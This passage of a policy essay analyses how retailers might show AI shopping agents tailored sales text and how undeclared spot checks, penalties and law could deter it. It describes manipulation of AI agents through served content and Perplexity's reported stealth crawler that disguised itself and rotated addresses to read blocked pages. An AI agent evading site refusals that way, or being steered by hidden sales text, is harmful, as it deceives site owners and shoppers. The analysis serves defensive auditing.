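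Access is again a problem, because about a tenth of sites refuse any client that isn't a full browser. PARALLAX leaves out a site if any of the three Chrome requests fails. A repeat sweep excluded 816 sites for this reason, and those sites had refused requests under AI names much more often than the others. A programme should list such sites as unchecked, because counting them as honest would reward the sites that are best at blocking checks.

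A spot check must also go unnoticed. The four requests a vendor needs are less conspicuous than PARALLAX's 18, but if the three browser requests come from different home connections, regional prices and adverts make the browser copies differ more from one another, so a small piece of tailoring is harder to detect.

None of these calculations protects against a site that recognises the auditor's browser requests and gives them the sales text too. The two copies then match, and so does the control, so the auditor measures a very low false alarm rate while missing the tailoring.

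## Who can punish a site that tailors its pages

The calculations so far assume that a retailer loses $100,000 when a check exposes its tailoring. An auditor can rarely impose such a loss itself, so it has to rely on a search engine to demote the retailer, an AI company to stop citing it or buying from it, a regulator to fine it, or the press to embarrass it.

### Google's rules and other companies' agents

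Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. The definition now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google clarified the definition on 15 May 2026 and added no new rules.

The retailer breaks these rules if it shows its sales text to Google's crawler so that Google's AI answers recommend the more expensive vacuum cleaner, but probably not if it shows the text only to ChatGPT's agent. Google defines cloaking as presenting different content to users and search engines in order to manipulate search rankings and mislead users. When only ChatGPT's agent gets the sales text, Google's crawler sees the same page as a person, and the retailer's position in Google's results stays the same.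 TIME's adverts for agents are a real example, because TIME withheld them from Googlebot.

Google could still act, because it reserves the right to penalise any spam it detects and separately bans "intentionally displaying false information about a business or service". But it would need the copy that ChatGPT's agent received, which only OpenAI can reliably supply, and Google has little reason to protect a competitor's users.

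When a human reviewer at Google finds a violation, Google can take a "manual action", which lowers the site's pages in its results or leaves them out. According to Google's *Manual actions report*, the owner receives a notice and has to fix every affected page, because fixing only some of them doesn't bring back any of the traffic. The owner then sends a reconsideration request that explains the problem and documents the repair. Most reviews take several days or weeks.

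Google also lets site owners fetch a page through its crawler and compare the result with what they see in a browser. An AI company could offer the same tool for its agent. Honest retailers could then find an outdated price in their bare-text pages before a spot check, and the tool would reveal nothing about undeclared visits.

In April 2026 Google announced that it may use reports from the public to take manual action. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) notes, from memory, that Google had previously said it did not use reports this way. Google now also forwards the text of a report, word for word, to the site's owner. An auditor that reports a site should therefore leave out when and from where it made its undeclared fetch.

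### What the AI companies have published

Microsoft has gone furthest in its rules against manipulating AI. Search Engine Journal reports that the company rewrote its guidelines for site owners in February 2026 to cover its Copilot assistant as well as Bing. The guidelines now have a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation, and their rule on keyword stuffing also covers language designed to trigger citations or AI responses. The original 2024 rule on prompt injection threatened demotion or delisting, according to Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*.

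According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)* (2026), the new guidelines also apply to "grounding API results", which are search results that Microsoft supplies to developers for their own AI systems. A site that Bing delists could therefore disappear from other companies' products too. But the rules are about manipulating Microsoft's systems. It is also unclear whether a page that merely praises an expensive vacuum cleaner would count as manipulation.

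OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* guidance for site owners covers letting its crawler in, keeping pages out of ChatGPT and labelling buttons so that agents can use them. It has no rule against showing agents different content. OpenAI is stricter with companies that do business with it. Its *Agentic Commerce* documentation warns merchants who supply product data that OpenAI may remove a product or ban a seller for deceptive practices. Its *Ad policies*, updated in November 2026, forbid advertisers to hide violating content from reviewers, with penalties ranging from rejecting an advert to closing the account. OpenAI could cover tailored pages by adding a sentence to each document.

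OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* also invites shoppers to report products that break its policies, but shoppers are unlikely to report tailoring because they never see the version of the page shown to the agent.

Anthropic tells site owners what its three bots do and how to block them. Perplexity's guidance, as quoted by Hartzer, describes its two fetchers and the rules each follows. Neither company appears to have published a rule on tailoring pages.

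A company can drop a site without publishing a rule. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI* news page reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while their Google rankings held steady. But an unexplained drop doesn't deter tailoring, because publishers can't tell what they did wrong, if anything. Google took a better approach in *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (2026), which gave site owners two months' notice before the company began to penalise sites that stop visitors from using the back button.

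### How long past penalties lasted

In February 2006 Google removed BMW's German site from its results. Cutts's *Ramping up on international webspam* showed that Google's crawler received one page, while a script immediately sent human visitors to a completely different one. Google wanted to know who had created the pages and wanted assurance that they would not return. A BMW spokesman told DW that the company was not misleading its users, but BMW removed the pages. Cutts's *Recent reinclusions* then announced that Google had readmitted BMW and the office equipment maker Ricoh, which had used similar pages.

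BMW was out of Google for three days. Search Engine Watch's *Welcome Back To Google, BMW* (2006) compares this with 42 days for WhenU, an advertising software company, and two days or less for WordPress, the blogging software. Cutts also mentioned a car maker that Google had removed for hidden text. The removal was set for 30 days, and Google was ending it two days early.

BMW's losses are unknown, but there are figures for a later case. Overstock, an American online retailer, had offered discounts to students and university staff in exchange for links from university websites. Google penalised it for 58 days, from 22 February to 21 April 2011. For searches such as "vacuum cleaner", Overstock fell from the first page of results to the fifth or sixth, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google Lifts Overstock.com Penalty* (2011).

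Overstock told investors that the penalty cut its revenue by about 5%, Digital Commerce 360 reports. Its revenue was about 500 million dollars in the first half of that year, so a 5% loss over 58 days cost it roughly 8 million dollars in sales. At its gross margin of 18%, that is about 1.4 million dollars in lost profit before marketing and other overheads.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Benzinga's *Overstock.com Blames Surprise Loss on Google Penalty* quotes the company as saying it made up for some of the lost revenue by spending more on other marketing, which adds to the true cost. But Overstock was explaining a poor result to its shareholders, so it had a reason to blame Google. Other companies may have suffered less. Search Engine Watch cites figures in which Overstock's traffic from Google fell by 32% between early January and late April, while traffic to JCPenney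 and Forbes, which Google had also penalised that winter, rose by 2%.

If an auditor checks a site on 2% of days and each check has a 50% chance of exposing tailoring, a loss of 1.4 million dollars deters tailoring worth up to 14,000 dollars a day. If Google had lifted the penalty after three days, Overstock would have lost about 75,000 dollars. A loss that size would deter only tailoring worth up to 750 dollars a day, which is very little for a company with daily sales of nearly 3 million dollars.

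### Whether a few days are enough

An AI company has less power to punish a site than Google does, because it can only take away the sales its own agent brings. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports a December 2025 survey in which 35% of Generation Z adults online in the US had used ChatGPT to search for products in the past month, compared with 23% of Generation X and less than 10% of older people. Not every search leads to a purchase, so ChatGPT's share of most retailers' sales was presumably much smaller.

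Suppose that the retailer makes 5,000 dollars a day in profit from honest sales through one company's agent, and that tailoring adds 1,000. The table applies the lengths of past penalties to this retailer, as if the agent had stopped buying from it completely:

| Removal as long as | Days | Cost to the retailer | Checks needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress, 2005 | 2 at most | 10,000 | 20% of days |
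| BMW, 2006 | 3 | 15,000 | 13% |
| The unnamed car maker, 2006 | 28 | 140,000 | 1.4% |
| WhenU, 2004 | 42 | 210,000 | 1.0% |
| Overstock, 2011 | 58 | 290,000 | 0.7% |

At a checking rate of 2%, the removal has to last at least 20 days for aqF to reach g. A removal like BMW's is much too short.

Google has a gentler remedy for AMP pages, a fast-loading format that some sites offer alongside their ordinary pages. It requires the two versions to be "essentially the same" and shows searchers the ordinary page if they aren't. An AI company could similarly read the page the retailer shows to people instead of the one it shows to agents. This would protect shoppers but wouldn't penalise the retailer.

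Search engines restore large sites quickly because they need them in their results. When people complained about BMW's fast return, Cutts replied that Google had to weigh removing spam against removing sites that many people were looking for. A small site with hidden text could expect to wait two to three weeks. An AI company faces the same problem because a shopper who asks for a well-known retailer will be annoyed if the agent refuses to open its site.

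The AI company could avoid this problem by making the penalty narrower and longer. The agent could still open the retailer's site when a shopper asks for it by name, but stop suggesting it to people who just want a good vacuum cleaner. Few shoppers would notice, so the company could keep the penalty in place for two months. Overstock's penalty worked roughly like this, which may be why Google could sustain it for 58 days.

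### What publicity adds

Publicity set off most of these penalties. Search Engine Roundtable's *Overstock.com's Great Rankings Got Them Penalized In Google* (2011) traces JCPenney's penalty to a reporter, Forbes's to the article's author and Overstock's to an open discussion on the WebmasterWorld forum. Search Engine Watch observed in 2006 that spam disappeared faster after public exposure than after a complaint through the official form. An auditor with no power to punish can therefore cause a penalty by publishing what it finds.

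Press coverage can also hurt a site directly. Search Engine Watch's *Google Bans BMW Germany, Ricoh Germany* lists reports by the BBC, the Financial Times and several others, and this coverage may well have harmed BMW more than the three days of lost visits did. Instacart ended its price tests within two weeks of a critical report. But the auditor can't count on coverage, especially once it has caught many retailers.

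### Whether deceiving an agent deceives the buyer

American and European consumer law both prohibit misleading sales practices. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC asks whether a claim or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and whether it matters to their choice. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made. Neither test requires proof that the seller meant to deceive, but both concern whether consumers are misled, and the retailer gives its text to a program.

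If an agent repeats a retailer's false claim and the shopper believes it, the retailer is probably still liable, even though the claim reached the shopper through the agent. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a manufacturer sold underwear made partly of cotton under labels that suggested wool. The shops that bought it knew what the labels meant, but the US Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order against the manufacturer because the public did not.

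The case is harder if the agent completes the purchase and the shopper never reads about the product. The retailer could argue that it misled no person. A regulator could answer that the shopper relied on the agent's judgement and paid for something they would otherwise have rejected. No court or regulator appears to have decided this.

A page's content may matter more than who reads it. A false price or a missing safety recall makes a strong case under either law. A page that plays down the cheaper vacuum cleaner might contain only opinion, and American law allows vague praise that a reasonable buyer wouldn't take as fact. The EU directive may cover more of these pages, because it also applies to accurate information that deceives through its overall presentation.

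A regulator therefore has to show that the agent's copy was false or left out something important. The human copy can help, since it shows that the retailer knew about the recall, but the retailer will point out that anyone could have read about the recall in that copy.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deception. It has to obtain an order first, and in 2025 each violation of that order could bring a fine of up to $53,088. Some specific rules allow fines straight away, including the FTC's 2024 rule against fake reviews, which would fit a case where a site shows agents invented reviews.

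In the EU, when national authorities act together against a practice that affects several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's yearly turnover in those countries. A retailer with sales of 50 million euros in the affected countries could therefore be fined 2 million euros. If one exposure in 40 led to a fine of that size, the average penalty per exposure would rise by 50,000 euros, about half the penalty needed for deterrence at a 2% checking rate.

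### Proving what the server sent

An AI company needs only its own records to stop recommending a retailer. A regulator or a newspaper has to convince outsiders, and the retailer can deny that it ever sent the page.

The signatures that Willison found on requests from ChatGPT's agent prove who asked for a page, but not what the site sent back. Ordinary web encryption doesn't prove that either, because the browser and the server share the keys that protect the page in transit, and an auditor could use them to forge a recording of the visit.

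OpenAI's checkout system for merchants has the same gap. OpenAI signs the requests it sends to a merchant, but the headers it specifies for the merchant's reply include no signature. Merchants do sign later messages about the order, with a secret key that OpenAI also holds. The signature convinces OpenAI that the message is genuine, but it wouldn't convince a court, because OpenAI could have produced it.

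The standard behind signed requests also lets a server sign its replies with a private key. AI companies could require signed replies from any site that wants to serve agents a separate version of its pages. A retailer that tailors its pages would then have to give up the separate version or sign pages that could be used as evidence against it.

Until then, an auditor has to rely on witnesses. After a first finding, and before the retailer hears of it, an independent laboratory could make the undeclared fetch itself while watching the AI company send a new declared request. The auditor can also send a digital fingerprint of every copy to a timestamping service as soon as the copy arrives. This proves that nobody edited the copy afterwards, though not that it came from the retailer. A regulator can also order the retailer to hand over its server code and logs.

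### Warnings and appeals

BMW complained that Google had not contacted it before removing its site. A warning is the right response to an innocent error, such as an outdated price. But if every site gets a warning first, the first offense goes unpunished. At a 2% checking rate, the example retailer could tailor its pages for 100 days on average before being caught, and keep the 100,000 dollars it earned. The auditor can at least prevent a second long run by checking the site every day after a warning, which would expose renewed tailoring in about two days. It should skip the warning if a retailer hides a safety recall from agents.

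Giving the retailer a chance to explain before the penalty starts is much cheaper than reviewing the case afterwards. A three-day delay lets a tailoring retailer earn another 3,000 dollars, which raises the necessary checking rate only from 2% to 2.06%. Google generally penalizes first and reviews later. If an AI company wrongly dropped the retailer and took two weeks to review the case, the mistake would cost 70,000 dollars. To let the retailer defend itself, the auditor should show it the whole declared copy and the disputed passage, but not the details of the undeclared visit.

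An AI company that sells adverts to retailers also needs an outside party to hear appeals. Google has accepted outside involvement for one of its rules, on third-party content placed on a well-known site to benefit from that site's ranking. In the European Economic Area, Google no longer applies manual actions under this rule, but may instead rank the content separately from the rest of the site. Eligible sites that still disagree after a reconsideration request can take the dispute to mediation.

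### Sharing the cost and the findings

If the retailer shows the same sales text to every company's agent, one company's checks protect its competitors' customers too. For example, a checking programme might cost 7.3 million dollars a year in a market with four AI companies of equal size. If deterring tailoring were worth 20 million a year to the four together, or 5 million each, none would pay for the programme alone, although all of them would profit from splitting the cost. The company that punishes the retailer also puts itself at a disadvantage, because its agent stops suggesting the retailer's bargains while its competitors' agents continue.

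When a retailer tailors its pages for only one company's agent, that company gets the whole benefit of its checks. Sharing the findings still helps because it increases the penalty. If each of the four agents brings the retailer 5,000 dollars a day in profit, the retailer loses 50,000 dollars when one removes it for ten days and 200,000 when all four do, so the checking rate needed to deter tailoring falls from 4% to 1%.

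Penalties have spread between companies before. In its coverage of the BMW case, Out-Law reported that a site removed from Google's index also disappeared from the results on Google's partners' sites. A newer example involves a misbehaving crawler rather than a website. Cloudflare reported in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that customers had complained that Perplexity was still reading pages they had blocked it from. Cloudflare ran tests, removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added a block to the rules it manages for customers. One investigation served many websites, and a shared service could similarly investigate reports of tailoring on behalf of many AI companies.

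A shared list also spreads mistakes, so each company should repeat the comparison with its own declared fetch before it acts. This would also show whether the retailer tailors pages for that company's agent. Competitors that agree to boycott a seller may be breaking competition law, so it is legally safer for them to share the evidence and each make its own decision.

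## Whether an undeclared fetch is permitted

An auditor collecting evidence against a retailer usually has to conceal its identity when it visits the retailer's site. Many site owners consider such visits misconduct, and Amazon has gone to court over a shopping agent that did not identify itself. Even a well-founded penalty will look unfair if the auditor broke the rules to collect the evidence for it.

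### Why sites want bots to identify themselves

Site owners want to decide which bots may use their servers, and they can't if bots pose as people. Cloudflare expects an honest bot to identify itself, have a clear purpose, obey robots.txt (a file that lists the pages a site wants bots to avoid) and never get around security protections. An undeclared spot check can't identify itself, so it deliberately breaks these rules.

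Akamai, which also delivers and protects websites, has similar expectations. Brent Maynard of Akamai described them in *Thank you and follow up*, an exchange with McKenna (2025) on a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Maynard thinks a good bot follows a site's published policy, keeps a consistent identity, and slows down or stops when asked. Maynard's examples of bad conduct include rotating between network addresses, but an auditor has to rotate its connections to stay unrecognised.

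Hidden visits also distort a site's statistics. Sites study how people use their pages, and unrecognised bots make the results less useful or even useless, as Nottingham (2026) points out in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, a draft written for the IETF. The Live Search bot distorted sites' statistics on a large scale.

Security is another concern, because a server can't distinguish a disguised checker from a criminal testing its defences. Amazon (2025) made this objection in a letter to the AI search company Perplexity, accusing it of "intentionally evading" identification of its shopping agent and so interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks.

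### Perplexity's hidden crawler

In August 2025 Cloudflare published the test that led it to remove Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Its staff had bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay away, and blocked Perplexity's declared bots. When they asked Perplexity about the domains, it still described what was on the pages.

Cloudflare reported that Perplexity also used an undeclared crawler that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. This crawler used addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between them when a site blocked it. It made 3 to 6 million requests a day, while the declared crawler, Perplexity-User, made 20 to 25 million. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped, and no disguised crawler visited afterward.

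A Perplexity spokesperson called Cloudflare's report a "publicity stunt" with "a lot of misunderstandings", according to The Verge's *Cloudflare says Perplexity’s AI bots are ‘stealth crawling’ blocked sites*. Cloudflare had a commercial interest, because a month earlier it had started helping websites charge AI companies for crawling. But Perplexity did not explain in its reply how it could describe pages that were closed to its declared bots.

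A vendor that ran spot checks would risk the same sanction. Judging by Chen and colleagues' figures, Anthropic's fetcher could lose access to roughly one popular site in seven if every site stopped treating it as verified. A vendor should therefore agree with companies such as Cloudflare on rules for its checks before it starts. It should not tell them which addresses it will use, since they also sell bot detection to the sites being checked.

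Spot checks send fewer disguised requests than Perplexity's crawler did and spread them over more sites, which should help in such talks. A programme that makes 20,000 checks a day, with three undeclared fetches each, sends 60,000 disguised requests a day across a million sites. Perplexity's hidden crawler sent at least 50 times as many to tens of thousands of domains.

More importantly, the hidden crawler collected pages that sites had refused to serve to the declared one. A spot check never needs to do this, because a site that refuses an agent can't show it a tailored page. The checker can limit itself to pages that the site has just served to the declared agent.

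### The case for an unannounced visit

If the auditor's browser announced a spot check, the retailer could send it the agents' page and so control what the auditor sees. Housing testers and the FDA's underage buyers hide their purpose to avoid the same problem.

McKenna, whose company Sequentum works in web scraping, told the IETF list that many legitimate bots won't identify themselves. That view suits a scraping company, but the civil liberties organisation ACLU (2026) shares part of it, telling a US appeals court that journalists and researchers need automated tools to hold online platforms to account.

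Nottingham also reports that some people see bots as a check on powerful sites, but adds that some bots have disproportionate power over sites. That could be true of a large AI company's bots when they secretly inspect small shops, which is a reason to have an outside body run the checks.

Site owners' most serious complaints are about heavy traffic and bots that ignore refusals. A spot check can avoid both problems, but it still has to conceal what it is. That concealment is easiest to justify on sites that choose to serve agents, because shoppers who use agents then rely on a version of the page they never see.

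### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most relevant American case is about Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which runs on the user's own computer. Its optional AI assistant can shop on Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

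Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court barred the assistant from Amazon. On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, lifted the ban.

The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, so Amazon had to show that Perplexity had accessed its servers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out why the judges thought it probably couldn't:

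1. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers never do.
2. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not amount to entering Amazon's computers.
3. The assistant can't be the intruder, because the law applies to persons.
4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.

The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. They limited their decision to the CFAA's meaning of "access" and the facts before them.

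On 10 September the appeals court rejected another request from Amazon and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Because the ruling depends heavily on how Comet works, a factual mistake about this could change the outcome.

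### A check that no user requested

The reasoning does not cover an ordinary spot check, in which a vendor fetches a page for its own comparison. The vendor's computer contacts the retailer's server directly, and no user has asked for the page. Ropes & Gray warn that direct contact may lead to a different result, and Wilson Sonsini advise companies that run agents to avoid such contact.

This doesn't make the fetch illegal, because the retailer would still have to show that the vendor lacked authorization. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization", and a product page that anyone can open is public in the same sense.

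A company that sues under the CFAA must also show a loss of at least 5,000 dollars within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). At a checking rate of 2%, three undeclared fetches per check come to about 22 page views a year. These cost the retailer almost nothing, though it might try to count what it spent investigating them as part of its loss.

A vendor can reduce the risk further by changing who makes the fetch. If its agent runs in the shopper's browser, the agent can occasionally load a page undeclared to answer the shopper's question, which is close to what Comet does. Collecting pages through volunteers' browsers also looks safe. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a court declined to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that passively collected data already sent to the user's computer. An extension that saves a volunteer's copy of a product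 page does much the same.

| Source of the undeclared copy | Closest ruling | Risk under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in a shopper's browser, answering a question | *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Low |
| Extension in a volunteer's browser | *Meta v. BrandTotal* | Low |
| Vendor's or auditor's own fetch of a public page | *hiQ v. LinkedIn* | Probably low |
| Vendor's or auditor's own visit behind a login | *Facebook v. Power Ventures* | Serious |

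In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook's website. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) most strongly protects data behind barriers such as logins. The Ninth Circuit covers only the western United States, so judges elsewhere could decide differently.

### Discrimination tests and contract terms

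Researchers who wanted to find out whether job sites discriminate by race and gender faced a similar legal problem. They planned to give the sites false information, which the sites' terms of service forbade, and feared prosecution under the CFAA, so they sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Sandvig v. Barr*).

In March 2020 Judge John Bates ruled that breaking a site's terms could lead to civil liability but not criminal charges, according to Engadget's *Court finds algorithm bias studies don't violate US anti-hacking law* (2020). He then dismissed the case as moot. The researchers' lawyers appealed even though Bates had agreed with them, because no order prevented the government from prosecuting their clients. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren* (2021). According to ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr*, the law doesn't apply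 to someone who has authorized access to a system but uses it improperly, for example by violating its terms.

A spot check involves less deception than these tests did. The researchers planned to submit false information, whereas a checker only loads a page under an ordinary browser's name.

An undeclared fetch still risks a breach-of-contract claim. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. hiQ won the argument over public data but lost on LinkedIn's user agreement, which it had breached by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Amazon now relies on its terms too. When it blocked Meta's shopping assistant Muse in September 2026, users saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent was violating its Conditions of Use.

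A contract requires agreement, and someone who loads one public page without an account can argue that they never agreed to the site's terms. The argument is weaker for a large AI company whose lawyers know the terms, and weaker still if the site's owner has written to object. Volunteers with shop accounts have probably accepted the terms, so a programme should promise to pay their legal costs.

A retailer that was tailoring its pages would have a good reason not to sue, because the vendor's lawyers could demand the retailer's server code and the lawsuit would draw attention to the pages. An honest retailer would have less to hide, but it would also have suffered little harm.

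### Regulators' power to buy in disguise

European consumer authorities are in a stronger position. Article 9 of Regulation 2017/2394, which governs their cross-border cooperation, requires that they have the power to make test purchases, under a cover identity if necessary, to detect violations and obtain evidence. An authority could have an AI agent buy the vacuum cleaner, buy another itself as an anonymous shopper, and compare the pages that led to each sale.

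The article covers only purchases, but an authority that may buy a product without identifying itself can presumably view the product's page the same way. An AI company or consumer group has no such power of its own. However, the regulation lets an authority instruct a designated outside body to gather information, so an auditor could work on an authority's behalf where national law allows it.

### The debate over bot authentication

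An IETF working group is standardising Web Bot Auth, the method ChatGPT's agent uses to sign its requests. People involved disagree about what sites should be able to do once they know which bot is visiting. Nottingham lists the possible uses in a draft without taking sides, and expects it to be controversial for sites to serve a bot different content without its agreement.

Some sites want to give trusted bots extra information, but it seems more common for sites to want to hide things such as prices from bots they distrust. Defenders of the practice say a site has a right to speak differently to different audiences, while critics worry about the lack of transparency, particularly on powerful sites. Nottingham notes that a bot sites can't distinguish from a browser would probably still be able to operate, as a spot check requires.

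That may become harder if a standard leads to a web where every bot has to authenticate itself, a concern the draft also records. Sites might then treat any unsigned visitor as suspicious unless it behaved convincingly like a person, and an undeclared fetch would be less likely to expose a tailored page.

### Anonymous credentials

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose that bots prove they meet certain standards without revealing who runs them. A shopping agent would use the system as follows:

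1. The agent registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks applicants against a policy, such as being a registered company. The anchor gives the agent a signed endorsement.
2. On its first visit to a retailer, the agent sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it holds a valid endorsement without revealing the endorsement itself. The proof contains a code that lets the retailer notice if anyone uses the same endorsement twice within a set period.
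3. The retailer, or a service that works with it, issues the agent a credential with a limit on its use.
4. The agent uses the credential for later requests. The retailer can't use it to link those requests to one another or to the agent's registration.

If Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents register with the same anchor, the retailer learns only that the anchor vouches for its visitor. The retailer has to set the same usage limit for all of that anchor's agents. It therefore can't use the credential to show sales text only to Claude.

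But the credential may still reveal that the visitor is a bot. If an anchor endorses only bots, anyone who presents its credential must be a bot. The retailer can then show the sales text to every visitor with that credential and the ordinary page to everyone else. To prevent this, people's browsers would have to use credentials from the same anchors, or from a group of anchors that the retailer couldn't tell apart. Rescorla and Barnes list separate content for bots and people among the uses their system supports.

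The system would still make spot checks more effective. A retailer that couldn't tell vendors' agents apart would have to tailor its pages for all of them or none, so one vendor's checks would also protect its competitors' customers.

An outside auditor would gain even more, because it could register with the anchor and send declared requests that look like any vendor's. In the earlier example, this would raise its exposure chance from 0.07 to 0.68, the same as a vendor's. This assumes that the retailer relies only on the credential, but network addresses and browser fingerprints could still identify a vendor. The proposal is also at an early stage, and its security has had little analysis.

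### Rules for checkers and what they cost

A checking programme can meet most objections by following a few public rules. The table estimates how much each rule would lower the exposure chance of a vendor's checks, which starts at 0.68. The reductions are assumptions, chosen to show their combined effect.

| Rule | Objection it answers | Effect on the exposure chance |
|---|---|---|
| Make only a few fetches per check | Heavy traffic | None |
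| Check only pages that the site has just served to the declared agent | Ignored refusals | None |
| Stop if the site refuses or challenges the undeclared visitor | Getting around security | Falls to 0.62 if one successful check in ten would have needed a retry |
| Never log in, fill a basket or buy | False accounts and broken contracts | None on public pages, but tailoring behind a login goes undetected |
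| Load no adverts or visitor-counting scripts | Distorted statistics | Falls to 0.65 if one site in twenty turns such visitors away |
| Disclose the connections used, a year later | Secrecy | Falls to 0.60 if sites learn enough to lower the disguise's success from 0.8 to 0.7 |
| Let an independent auditor run the checks | Abuse by the vendor | None if the vendor still sends the declared requests |

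These rules together lower the chance of exposure on public pages to about 0.51. To deter a retailer that gains 1,000 dollars a day and would lose 100,000 if exposed, the vendor has to check once every 51 days instead of once every 68. The few extra checks are worthwhile because the vendor can defend the programme in public.

A robots.txt file can set different rules for different bots, so a retailer could admit ChatGPT-User by name and forbid all other bots. If the checker obeyed the general ban, any retailer could exempt itself from checks by adding a few lines to the file. The checker should instead follow the rules for the declared agent whose page it is comparing. This skips no useful checks, because a page that is closed to the agent doesn't need one.

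An auditor that stops after a refusal does not immediately retry from another connection, because that would look too much like what Perplexity's crawler did. It can keep the site on its normal schedule, and the next check will use a different connection anyway.

Skipping adverts helps the comparison by removing much of the ordinary difference between two copies, but it can also create a false alarm. If a retailer shows a promotion to agents as text and to people as an advert, a copy without adverts will make it look as if only agents received it. Before accusing the retailer, the auditor should ask a volunteer to look at the full page.

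The auditor has to delay disclosure until it has retired the connections it used. Before then, it should not answer a site's questions about individual visits, since a retailer could ask about every suspicious visitor and learn which ones were checks. It can safely publish from the start the programme's purpose, rules, contact address and total number of fetches.

An independent auditor should also keep the undeclared copies away from the vendor's other products. Otherwise, the vendor could collect training data under the pretext of spot checks. With this separation, the vendor could not use an undeclared copy to answer shoppers, unless the agent fetched it in the shopper's own browser for that purpose.

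The vendor can get some sites' consent to undeclared checks instead of relying on a disguise whose legality is doubtful. Merchants that sell through an AI company's checkout already accept its terms, and those terms could allow occasional undeclared checks without saying when they will happen. For other sites, the vendor could give public notice that admitting its agent means accepting such checks. A notice isn't a contract, but a site that objects can avoid the checks by refusing the agent.
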